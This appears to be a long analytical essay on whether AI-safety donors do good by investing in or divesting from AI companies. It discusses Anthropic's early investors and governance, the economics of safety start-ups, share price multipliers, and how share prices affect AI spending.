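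NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, his and his wife Cari Tuna's grantmaking organization. A spokesperson said the couple later gave the stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. The nonprofit's name isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who now votes the shares or when they will be sold.

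FTX was by far the largest of the three investors, and the only one known to have bought non-voting shares. After it collapsed, its estate sold the shares to the highest bidders to repay creditors. The stake was about 8% of Anthropic, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million, though that sum may not cover the whole stake. An investor who wants her shares to stay with people who care about safety must arrange that before she goes bankrupt or dies.

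### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, wrote in the thread *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* that without him and Moskovitz, venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He had the impression that the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. A critic replied that the company might have struggled if safety advocates had refused to support it. Tallinn conceded that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he wasn't sure.

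He has an obvious interest in believing that his money made no difference. But venture capitalists funded several other companies started by people who had left OpenAI, which supports his claim. The critic also came to accept that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

Tallinn's aim of displacing careless investors only makes sense if another investor was ready to pay. In that case, his cheque added little to AI spending, and the company got a shareholder who worries about safety and gives away his profits. If nobody else was ready, he displaced no one and helped to start an AI company. But a company with plenty of other offers has little reason to listen to any one investor, so the easier an investment is to excuse on these grounds, the less influence it is likely to bring.

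The profits are easier to measure. If Tallinn could sell at the IPO price, and an index fund would have doubled his $60 million, investing in Anthropic gave him about $15.5 billion more to donate (W in the first section). If his investment led AI companies to spend an extra $60 million (C), it did more good than harm unless a dollar of AI spending does over 250 times as much harm as a dollar of safety money does good.

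But C could be much larger than his cheque. If there was a 1% chance that Anthropic wouldn't have existed without him, he is responsible on average for 1% of everything it does. A rough measure of everything it does is the $141 billion it had raised by June 2026, a figure that *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from the company's prospectus. C is then $1.4 billion, and the ratio falls from over 250 to about 11. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 1.1. Both ratios are rough, because ignoring the customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival makes them too low, and ignoring the rivals that sped up in response to Anthropic makes them too high.

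The size of the profit is also weak evidence about whether the next such investment would be a good idea. According to NDTV Profit, CNBC reported that Tallinn hadn't expected to make any money from Anthropic. Most start-ups fail, and a donor who copies him today is unlikely to find another company that rises 260-fold.

Tallinn defends his policy as a mission hedger would, arguing that his giving rises with his wealth and is needed more in worlds where AI progresses faster. But he admits that stakes in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy doesn't work well if dangerous AI comes very soon. The critic noticed that grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, yet its evaluators couldn't make every grant they wanted to. Tallinn said the shortfall was partly because so much of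 his wealth was tied up.

Tallinn takes one criticism more seriously. An investor can ask what would happen if everyone who thinks as she does made the same decision, rather than what her own decision changes. "Someone else would have paid" is then a weaker excuse, because some of those other people share her worries and could also refuse. Tallinn brought this up because the computer scientist Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai didn't accept the argument, because he thinks people differ too much for one person's choice to be much evidence of another's. He had declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought made catastrophe more likely, or become biased in the company's favor.

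Tallinn had also hesitated over the signal that investing would send. The critic suggested that an investor with doubts about a company could publish them before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there would know what to watch for. This would do the investor little harm if the company really wants her as a shareholder, and would make it easier for her to criticise the company later.

### How much influence he got

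By his own account, Tallinn gained very little influence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". Anthropic said it doesn't sign petitions.

In April 2026, an interviewer on the podcast Manifold asked him whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its Mythos model. He said he hadn't, at least not directly. He added that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew, and that events moved too fast for someone who didn't live nearby to follow. He said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

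He might have had more influence as a director, but he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted. Any donor who also campaigns for regulation would face the same choice, since directors owe duties to the company, and the campaign might harm it.

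Even a board seat may not give an investor lasting influence. Tallinn had one at DeepMind, but outside investors lost whatever say they had when Google bought the company. He told Manifold that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had once planned to build a comfortable lead over other developers and then use that lead to slow down and work on safety. The plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and others caught up. An investor who persuaded one company to slow down might likewise only hand the lead to another.

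Early investors may still have had an effect. Tallinn considers Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, and said in 2023 that it could have released its first chatbot, Claude, much earlier. But the founders were worried about safety before they met their investors, and left OpenAI partly for that reason. To claim credit, an investor would have to point to a decision the founders would otherwise have made differently, and Tallinn hasn't named one. He has shifted his efforts towards building public demand for regulation.

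### What an Anthropic shareholder can vote on

Someone who buys Anthropic shares today has even less power than the early investors did. The company has five classes of shares, described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and most earlier investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
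| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

All the Class A shareholders have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The prospectus warns that they can't change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The co-founders decide among themselves by majority, so any four can control the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Google and Amazon, two of the company's most important partners, hold Class N shares, which give them almost no vote. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares.

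The trust is a separate check on the founders. It has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and is meant to make the board consider the public as well as profit. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace most of the directors who have that power. thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body, and doubts that it will do much for AI safety. He also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

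This arrangement may still suit a safety-minded shareholder who trusts the founders, because it makes her vote worthless but also protects the company from shareholders who want faster releases. After most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that, according to the prospectus, the structure could also lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

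Shareholders may not be the main threat to a company's mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the pressure to put profit first comes from staff who are paid in shares and from large technology companies that supply computing power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees and Microsoft got him reinstated within days. If the chapter is right, a safety-minded employee at Anthropic has more power than a safety-minded investor. According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so these votes go mostly to the people with the least to gain from a higher share price.

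### When voting does more than selling

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors and can put resolutions to a vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales built a model to compare voting with selling in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They find that if most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads companies to do what is best for society, while selling generally doesn't.

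Suppose a company could spend $100 million on safety measures that would prevent $300 million of harm to the public. An investor owns one millionth of its shares, so the measures would cost her $100. She values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of her own.

If a shareholder sells her shares in protest, she might lose $5 in fees and poorer diversification. Because somebody else buys the shares, the harm falls by only perhaps $100, which is worth 10 cents to her, so she doesn't sell. If her vote decided whether the company takes measures to prevent the harm, she would vote in favor. Preventing the harm is worth $300,000 to her, while she would lose $100 herself and the cost to the other shareholders matters to her as much as $100,000 of her own. Her vote will rarely be decisive, but she loses nothing by voting when it isn't, so she may as well vote as if it will be.

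The model works only if most of the votes belong to people who care at least a little about strangers. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally gives the best result. It also helps if each investor owns only a small part of the company. Someone with 10% of the shares would lose $10 million from the same measures and would vote against them unless he cared about strangers much more than she does.

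Most large AI companies don't meet the condition. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have about half of those at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. At Anthropic, the other shareholders could all vote the same way and still lose. Microsoft comes closest to the model because every share has one vote and no one owns a controlling stake, but fund managers cast many of those votes for savers who never see the resolutions. In 2023 and 2024, shareholders at all three listed companies voted down resolutions asking for reports on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. Most such resolutions are only advisory, so a company could ignore one even if it passed.

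Activist shareholders can be right about a risk even when their resolutions fail. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. The activists had warned other shareholders of a real cost, but Meta agreed to pay it only under legal pressure.

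Hart and Zingales had earlier described "amoral drift", a process by which a company can come to act unethically even when its shareholders have moral principles. A bidder offers a high price for the shares and plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she feels no responsibility and sells. Managers anticipate such bids and adopt the harmful plan themselves to keep their jobs. Special founder shares are one remedy Hart and Zingales propose, so Anthropic has in effect chosen protection from bad shareholders, even though this limits how much good ones can help.

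### Companies that sell safety

Venture investors can also fund safety companies, which avoids the problem of funding AI developers. Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, and its customers can use what they find to change how a model behaves. Irregular tests new models in simulated cyberattacks to see how much they would help a hacker, and develops defences against such attacks. If these companies succeed, AI becomes safer and their investors make money.

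An investor can take credit only if she provides money or help that ordinary investors would not, a test called additionality. Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's 2025 funding round, with Anthropic among the other investors, and Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures backed Irregular the same year. Menlo, Sequoia and Redpoint are ordinary venture firms looking for a profit. A safety donor who bought a small part of either round would probably have failed the test, because she would mostly have taken the place of another investor.

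An investment is more likely to be additional before such firms are interested. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 to make small, early investments in safety start-ups, and Juniper Ventures also specialises in them. A specialist may recognise a good idea that a general investor would miss, and can provide help other than money, such as introducing a founder to the security team at an AI developer.

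The table compares three hypothetical start-ups that each receive $100,000 from a donor. Her expected loss is relative to what an index fund would have earned.

| Start-up | Chance that someone else would have paid | Extra money for the start-up | Donor's expected loss | Extra money per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with venture firms | 95% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0.50 |
| Promising but overlooked | 50% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $2.50 |
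| No likely customers | 5% | $95,000 | $95,000 | $1.00 |

A grant to a charity that no one else would have funded provides $1 of extra money for every dollar the donor gives up. Investing in the overlooked start-up provides more, because she expects to get most of her money back and can give it away later. Investing in the start-up without customers is no better than the grant. Investing in the popular start-up is worse, unless she expects it to beat the index fund, in which case the reason to buy it is profit rather than AI safety. In general, an investment beats the grant if the chance that her money makes a difference is greater than the fraction of it she expects to lose.

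This assumes that a dollar does as much good in the company as in the charity. Halstead warned that it is hard to find a company that either makes a profit or does good, and very hard to find one that does both. Investors often only count customers or sales, while a good charity evaluator spends hundreds of hours a year checking what a programme achieves.

### What customers will pay for

A safety company's best customers are usually AI developers, who may not want to buy what the public most needs. A developer will pay for a tool that keeps its model from embarrassing the company. It has less reason to pay for research that would help its competitors just as much, or for a published report that its newest model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income might also hesitate to fail their models.

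Selling to customers does have one advantage over relying on donors, which is that customers stop buying a product that doesn't work. Halstead's example is the PlayPump, a roundabout that was supposed to pump water in African villages while children played on it. Donors paid for it because they liked the idea, so its makers never found out from the villagers that it didn't work well. A developer's engineers would soon stop paying for an interpretability tool that gave them no useful information. But sales only show that a tool is useful to the developer, and a tool that makes a chatbot more polite could sell as well as one that finds dangerous flaws.

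Demand may also move closer to what the public needs. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, as thezvi notes, and laws could require the same of other developers. Developers then couldn't simply drop an evaluator after a bad result. But ordinary investors would also notice the new market, so a donor's money would matter less as the business became more useful.

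Some safety products also make AI more capable. An advertisement on the Manifold page for Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training and testing AI models, offers $500,000 a year to an engineer who can design tests for misaligned behavior. It also says that the company has contributed to the breakthrough in leading models' coding abilities. A better understanding of how a model works internally could also help engineers make it safer, more capable or both.

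A safety start-up can still be worth funding if some of its work speeds up AI. If a quarter of its spending ends up speeding up AI and the rest makes AI safer, it does good overall unless a dollar spent on the first does more than three times as much harm as a dollar spent on the second does good. However, the proportion can change, and early investors may not be able to stop it. Anthropic started as a company focused on safety, but thezvi interprets its prospectus to mean that its core business plan is now to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

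### Why not just make a grant?

Halstead thought many of the best projects for protecting the long-term future were public goods, which markets rarely provide because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. His example was academic research into which global problems matter most. Advice to governments and safety research that any developer can read and use are also public goods. A donor who wants more of either should make a grant, since a company would have to keep the results secret or sell something else to pay for them.

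Safety companies have more room to grow than safety charities. Tallinn estimated in April 2026 that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and at most $1 billion on AI safety. Donors can't close much of that gap, but customers and ordinary investors could if safety work made money. A company can also offer its staff shares and higher pay than a charity can, which helps it compete with salaries like the one in the Mechanize advertisement.

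Whether investing does more good than donating can also change over time. Halstead thought that 30 years earlier, animal advocates might have done more good by investing in companies that make meat substitutes than by funding charities. By 2019 so many investors had entered the business that it was hard to find a good company that still needed money. Interpretability and security testing may already have reached that point, since large venture firms now compete to fund them. But a start-up may still depend on the few investors who understand its product if AI developers don't yet know they need it.

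## Do individual trades move share prices?

A donor who trades existing AI shares affects the companies only if she moves the price. Economists measure this impact with a multiplier, which is the percentage change in a share's price divided by the percentage of the company that someone buys or sells. If the multiplier is 1, buying 1% of a company raises its price by 1%. The multiplier is also the number of dollars that each dollar of purchases adds to the company's total market value.

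### Why the price should hardly move

Suppose most investors think a company's shares are worth $100 each, and a donor sells her shares for ethical reasons. The other investors learn nothing about the company's profits from her sale. If the price slips to $99.90, they can get the same profits for less, so they buy until the price is almost back to $100. The main effect of her sale is a change in who owns the shares.

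*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) reports that in standard financial models, the multiplier for a single company is about 0.001 or less, because investors can easily swap one share for a similar one. For the whole stock market, the multiplier in these models is 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.05, a government fund that bought a tenth of all American shares would raise their price by only 0.5%. Most economists seem to think this is about right. When Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people through Twitter and 102 through an online finance seminar how much a $1 billion purchase of American shares would add to the market's value, the median answer in both surveys was zero.

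### Why it moves at all

As Christiano argued about divestment, whoever buys the donor's shares takes on more of the company's risk and wants to be paid for it. In a 2001 model by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, a company's share price falls when some investors refuse to own it, because fewer people are left to share its risk.

Davies and Van Wesep use a similar model with two companies that are identical except that one does harm. A fraction α of investors will buy either company, and everyone else refuses the harmful one. The harmful company's shares are then cheaper by

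γ × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × (1 − α) ÷ α.

Here γ is the investors' risk aversion, σ is the volatility of each company's payout, and ρ is the correlation between the two payouts. The last part, (1 − α) ÷ α, is the number of extra shares that each remaining buyer must hold. The part with ρ shrinks towards zero as the payouts become more closely correlated, because a buyer who takes more shares of one company can hold fewer of the other.

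Suppose each share has an expected payout of $1 and a volatility of 25 cents, and risk aversion is 2. If 2% of investors refuse to own the harmful company and the correlation between the two companies is 0.9, its shares are 0.06% cheaper than the other company's. If half refuse, they are 3% cheaper. With a correlation of zero, the discounts are 0.3% and 14%. Refusing to own one AI company while buying its closest competitors should therefore have less effect than refusing to own any, because investors can't replace the risk of the whole industry so easily.

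### Markets with few bargain hunters

Gabaix and Koijen think the standard models greatly overestimate how many investors are ready to take the other side of a trade. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so they can't buy more just because shares are cheap. Hedge funds have more freedom, but they own less than 5% of the American market, and they sold heavily during the 2008 financial crisis.

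When funds keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, new demand can raise the market's value by more than the amount invested. In an extreme case, one fund owns every share in the market. It has $80 of shares and $20 of bonds, and it must keep 80% of its money in shares. A saver moves $1.25 of bonds into the fund, which tries to put $1 of that into shares but finds none for sale. It now has $21.25 of bonds, so its shares must be worth four times that, or $85, to satisfy the rule. The fund bids the price up until they are, so $1 of new demand adds $5 to the value of the market.

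Real markets have more than one owner, so Gabaix and Koijen also estimated the multiplier from data. This is hard because purchases and prices affect each other, and good news makes everyone want to buy at once. They used quarterly American data from 1993 to 2018 on the holdings of groups such as households, mutual funds and pension funds. Their method, called granular instrumental variables, removes the buying that the groups have in common and keeps the part specific to each group. A few groups are so large that even these specific purchases move the market, which provides something close to a natural experiment. They found that moving $1 from bonds to shares raises the value of the market by about $5, with estimates from $3 to $8, and that the effect is long-lasting.

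Later estimates also find a large multiplier but disagree about its size. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (Hahn, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates 4.5 to 5, using twelve groups of investors and data up to 2025. That version fails a statistical test, perhaps because the groups respond differently to prices. A version with only the six largest groups, which own more than 97% of the shares, passes the test and gives a multiplier of about 9. Gabaix and Koijen's original method gives negative multipliers for those six groups, which make no sense. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) estimates that demand falls by only 0.05% when prices rise by 1%, which implies a multiplier of 20. Because these studies use related methods, their agreement that the multiplier is large is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

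The multiplier for a single company is smaller, because Ford is a closer substitute for General Motors than bonds are for shares. Gabaix and Koijen collected earlier estimates and concluded that it is around 1. This figure applies to a donor who sells Nvidia and buys another company's shares. If she buys bonds instead, she also slightly lowers the price of shares in general.

AI shares as a group may fall in between. Three studies in the same collection found multipliers of about 5 for groups such as small companies or cheap-looking ones. If AI shares behave like these groups, a dollar spent on a basket of them raises their combined value by more than a dollar spent on one company's shares raises that company's value.

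Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, uses a different method and gets a similar average multiplier for single companies, 0.76. In his model, each investor has a price at which they would buy or sell, and slowly adjusts it towards the market price. A purchase moves the market price at once. Most of that move fades, but some of it lasts because investors come to accept the new price as normal. He calculates the multiplier from the volatility and trading volume of 950 American companies in 2019. It is a theoretical prediction rather than a measurement of what happened after particular purchases.

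### Shares that join an index

When the S&P 500 adds a company, index funds have to buy its shares whatever its prospects. These purchases convey no new information about the company, so they test whether buying alone can move a share price. Greenwood and Sammon (2025) found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that newly added shares beat the market by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s, but by less than 1% over the past decade.

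The price gain from joining the index shrank even though index funds were buying more of each new member's shares. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenwood and Sammon (2022) calculated that the funds bought almost none of those shares in the early 1990s and about 7% in recent years. They put the recent gain at 0.8%, which implies a multiplier of only about 0.1.

That is probably too low. More than 80% of new members now come from an index of medium-sized companies, up from about 40% in the 1990s. Funds that track that index must sell when the S&P 500 funds buy, so the net purchase is less than 7%. Companies that joined the S&P 500 directly in the late 2010s gained 2.2%, which implies a multiplier of about 0.3. Traders also try to guess which company will be next. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) finds that prices drift substantially before the announcement, so a measurement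 that starts at the announcement misses part of the effect.

Greenwood and Sammon think the market has become better at absorbing these purchases. Banks have set up trading desks that specialize in index changes, and professional investors are ready to sell to the index funds. Trading costs have also fallen, though mostly before the effect disappeared.

Other index studies give higher multipliers. Gabaix and Koijen list one study that gives a range of 0.7 to 2.5 and another, by Pavlova and Sikorskaya, that gives 1.5. But Hahn and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Pavlova and Sikorskaya that puts the multiplier at 0.3 to 0.5. For a large company today, a multiplier between 0.3 and 1 fits most of this evidence, and 2.5 is a high estimate.

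### A $10 million purchase

Suppose a company has 20 billion shares at $200 each, so it is worth $4 trillion, and a donor buys $10 million of its shares. The donor then owns 0.00025% of the company.

| Multiplier | Price rise | Rise in a $200 share | Rise in company value | Rise per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (standard models) | 0.00000025% | 0.00005 cents | $10,000 | $0.001 |
| 0.3 (recent direct index additions) | 0.000075% | 0.015 cents | $3 million | $0.30 |
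| 1 (typical estimate) | 0.00025% | 0.05 cents | $10 million | $1 |
| 2.5 (high estimate) | 0.000625% | 0.125 cents | $25 million | $2.50 |

With a multiplier of 1, the price rises by a twentieth of a cent. Nobody would notice that, but across all 20 billion shares it adds $10 million to the company's value, as much as the donor spent. The same purchase would raise a larger company's share price by a smaller percentage, but it would still add $10 million to that company's total value.

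In the forum thread *Ethical AI investments?*, one participant suggested that an investor can treat her effect on the price as zero if the price doesn't visibly change between the first share she sells and the last. Another replied that a low probability of having an effect doesn't make the expected effect negligible. The reply is right on this point, because exchanges normally quote prices in whole cents, so an expected change of a twentieth of a cent can mean a 1 in 20 chance of moving the price by a cent.

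The $10 million is an increase in what shareholders could in theory get for their shares, and the company receives none of it as cash. The company gains only if it uses its shares to pay for something. If it sells new shares worth 1% of its value over the following year, or $40 billion, a price rise of 0.00025% brings in an extra $100,000. That is one cent for each dollar the donor spent, coincidentally the same as the figure invented for the divestment example. If the company is buying back shares, it pays more for them. A participant in the thread pointed out that Microsoft had bought back more shares than it issued for several years, so in this respect a lower price would have helped it.

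He also proposed that a company can't gain more than $10 million from someone else's $10 million purchase, because otherwise it would profit by buying its own shares and keep buying until the advantage was gone. Whether a little extra cash changes how much AI a company builds is a separate question.

These figures also assume that the price change lasts. Under Bouchaud's rule, the immediate effect grows with the square root of the size of the trade. If the company's daily trading volume is $20 billion and its price typically moves 2.5% a day, the purchase initially raises the price by about 0.03%, or more than $1 billion in company value. Most of that fades, and only the much smaller lasting effect matters to a company that plans its share sales months ahead. Bouchaud suspects that even the lasting effect becomes much smaller after five years. A donor who buys AI shares as a hedge will also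 eventually sell them to fund her giving, which pushes the price back down, so she raises the price for at most as long as she owns the shares.

### What divestment has done to prices

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen produced the estimate mentioned earlier, that ethical divestment raised companies' cost of capital by 0.0035 percentage points. Berk told Stanford GSB that their mathematical model used the proportion of investors who avoid "dirty" companies and the proportion of companies that are dirty. About 2% of American stock market wealth was in socially conscious investments. When they used a much higher estimate of that share from a trade group for socially conscious investors, the effect rose to 0.08 percentage points. To change the cost of capital by at least 1%, at least 86% of investors would have to hold only clean shares.

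They also looked at companies whose status changed from clean to dirty, or the reverse, between the early 2000s and 2020. Their share prices moved very slightly, in line with the model.

Their result implies a much smaller fall in price than a multiplier of 1 does. The hypothetical company in the first section had earnings of $5 a share and a share price of $100, so its cost of capital was 5%. Raising that by 0.0035 percentage points lowers the price by about 7 cents, or 0.07%. But if the 2% of investors who divest would otherwise have owned 2% of the company, a multiplier of 1 implies a price fall of 2%, nearly 30 times as much. So economists who study price impact and those who study divestment disagree widely about the effect on the price. The practical difference is smaller, because a 2% fall raises the company's cost of capital only from 5% to about 5.1%.

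The campaign against apartheid in South Africa is the best-known real test. Davies and Van Wesep report that Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found the campaign had no discernible effect on the value of companies with ties to South Africa, or on South African financial markets. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because a share price often moves by 1% or 2% in a day for other reasons, which would easily hide a fall of 0.1%.

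Tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares do provide some evidence that prices fall when many investors avoid a stock. Davies and Van Wesep cite research showing that these "sin stocks" have fewer institutional owners and lower prices relative to the companies' assets. Investors have avoided these industries for a long time, which might have given prices time to adjust. But the shares may also be cheap because buyers expect lawsuits and new taxes.

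### When a campaign is large enough to matter

Even if a campaign lowers a company's share price, its managers may not respond as campaigners hope. Davies and Van Wesep point out that many executives receive shares worth a fixed number of dollars. Suppose an executive is due $1 million of shares, and each share will eventually pay $110. At a price of $100, she gets 10,000 shares and ends up with $1.1 million. If a campaign has lowered the price to $75, she gets 13,333 shares and ends up with almost $1.5 million. She would therefore lose money by giving in to the campaigners before she received her shares.

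This kind of pay is common. In a 2013 study of 190 large American companies, about 90% had guidelines for share grants, and three-quarters of those fixed the dollar value. An executive about to sell her shares has the opposite incentive, because she wants a high price now. Davies and Van Wesep leave out the damage a campaign can do to a company's reputation, which might influence managers more than the share price does.

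### Small firms, crowded trades and coordinated funds

A donor can have a much larger effect on a small company. In Bouchaud's calculations, the multiplier is about twice as high for companies worth $100 million as for those worth $1 trillion. Small companies are also more likely to need outside money. Suppose a company worth $500 million, with a multiplier of 1.5, is about to sell $100 million of new shares. If a donor buys $10 million of its shares, the price rises by 3% and the company raises an extra $3 million from the sale. That is 30 cents for each dollar the donor spent, compared with one cent in the $4 trillion example.

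Donors who own the same shares can lower the price they receive by all selling at once. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes a study by Coval and Stafford of mutual funds that had to sell shares because customers withdrew large sums. The prices of shares that many of the funds owned fell and later recovered. The same could happen to safety donors if an emergency made them all sell AI shares together. Suppose they sell $10 billion of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. With a multiplier of 1, the price is 1% lower by the end of the sale, and they receive about $50 million less than they would have at the starting price. With a multiplier of 5, which is possible if they are selling the whole AI sector, they receive about $250 million less. If the price then recovers, the company has lost very little, and the money the donors lost goes to the investors who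 bought their shares.

Funds that act together can move even a giant company's price. If they own 5% of it and all sell, a multiplier of 1 implies a fall of 5%. *Does divestment work?* (2021) discusses a study of 4,500 investment funds, which found that share prices fell when funds sold shares to reduce their portfolios' carbon emissions. The essay calls this unsurprising but questions the study's further claim that the selling caused companies to cut their emissions, since a higher carbon price could have caused both the selling and the cuts.

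It also argues that selling is more likely to change a company's behavior when investors stay in an industry and favor its better companies. An oil company can win back investors who want lower emissions than its competitors', but not investors who reject all oil. A coalition of funds could similarly sell shares only in AI developers that fail a published safety standard and buy shares in those that pass. This would probably move prices less than selling the whole industry would, but it would give each developer a reason to meet the standard.

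## Do share prices and new capital change how much AI gets built?

When a group of funds pushes down an AI company's share price, AI development slows only if the company then builds less. That depends mainly on how much outside money the company needs.

### From the share price to the building plan

A company's share price affects its funding most directly when it sells new shares, because at a lower price it must give up a larger stake to raise the same sum. The share price also affects borrowing. A company in trouble can sell shares to repay its lenders, so they feel safer when its shares are worth a lot. Some companies issue convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. A lender accepts a lower interest rate on these if it expects the shares to rise.

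A company with a low share price must also use more shares to pay its staff or buy other companies. If it makes up the difference in cash instead, it has less to spend on chips.

Managers may also treat the share price as information. If AI shares fall by 30%, an executive might conclude that investors have noticed weak demand, and cancel a data centre that the company could easily afford. An ordinary donor can't have much effect this way, because her trades are too small for any executive to notice. It is also hard to tell from the evidence how much prices affect building, because good news about AI both raises share prices and gives companies a reason to build. The two would rise together even if prices had no effect on building.

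### Companies that have to sell shares

Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler (2003) dealt with this problem in *When Does the Market Matter?* by comparing companies that need to sell shares with companies that don't. Suppose a company's shares are really worth $100 but sell for $80, and a data centre that costs $100 million would be worth $110 million. A company with spare cash builds it and gains $10 million. A company without cash would have to sell 1.25 million shares, really worth $125 million, to raise the $100 million. Its existing owners would lose about $15 million, so it doesn't build.

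If the same shares sell for $125, the company without cash can raise $100 million by giving up shares worth only $80 million. Spending that money on a data centre worth $85 million then still leaves its existing shareholders better off. A company with plenty of cash can also sell overpriced shares, but it can put the money in the bank instead of building a poor data centre.

Baker and his co-authors ranked American companies with an index that counts a company as more dependent on issuing new shares if it has low cash flow, small cash reserves, low dividends and high debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. This difference is better evidence of a financing effect than either group's response alone, since good news should affect both groups. Companies short of cash may differ from the others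 in other ways, so the evidence is still imperfect.

This result also fits the evidence that small American companies cut investment most when the SEC loosened restrictions on short selling. Companies that need outside funding are usually small, but some of the most valuable AI companies need it too.

### Who needs outside money in AI

Nvidia has enough spare money that a fall in its share price has little direct effect on how many chips it can make. It agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Nvidia's sales would fall more if its customers couldn't raise money.

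When the cloud giants paid for their data centres out of profits, there was a good argument that buying their shares couldn't affect AI spending, because they could already afford everything they wanted to build. Some investors still make that argument about Google and Microsoft. But Alphabet is now raising outside money too, and Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion from new shares in October 2026, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Alphabet's operations still bring in almost as much as it planned to spend on building in 2026, so a lower share price would make the last part of its plan more expensive without threatening the rest.

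CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is much more exposed. It had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its interest costs in the third quarter were $846 million, four times its operating income of $207 million, so it has no profits to fund expansion.

Anthropic has enough money to cover the first year of its computing commitments, but it needs either much higher revenue or more investment to cover the rest. At the end of June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. An index like the one Baker and his co-authors used would therefore class it as not needing new capital. But Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that it had signed agreements to pay more than $70 billion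 for computing over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045.

### Dollars of AI spending per dollar of shares

These differences can be combined with the multiplier from the previous section. Let M be the multiplier, e the percentage change in a company's AI spending when its share price changes by 1%, I its yearly AI spending and V its market value. Buying one dollar of existing shares then increases AI spending by roughly

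M × e × I ÷ V

dollars a year, for as long as the price stays higher. The table uses a multiplier of 1. The responses to a 10% price change are invented, but the last two are three times the first, in line with the difference that Baker and his co-authors found.

| Company | Market value | AI spending in a year | Assumed change in spending if the price changes by 10% | Extra spending per dollar of shares bought |
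|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company | $4 trillion | $200 billion | 1% | 0.5 cents |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $70 billion | 3% | 1.4 cents |
| CoreWeave | $27 billion | $38 billion | 3% | 42 cents |

CoreWeave planned to spend more on building in 2026 than all its shares were worth. This amounts to $1.40 of yearly AI spending per dollar of market value, compared with 5 cents at the cloud company. CoreWeave's market value is calculated here by multiplying its share price of $48.73 on 10 November by the number of shares implied by its reported loss per share.

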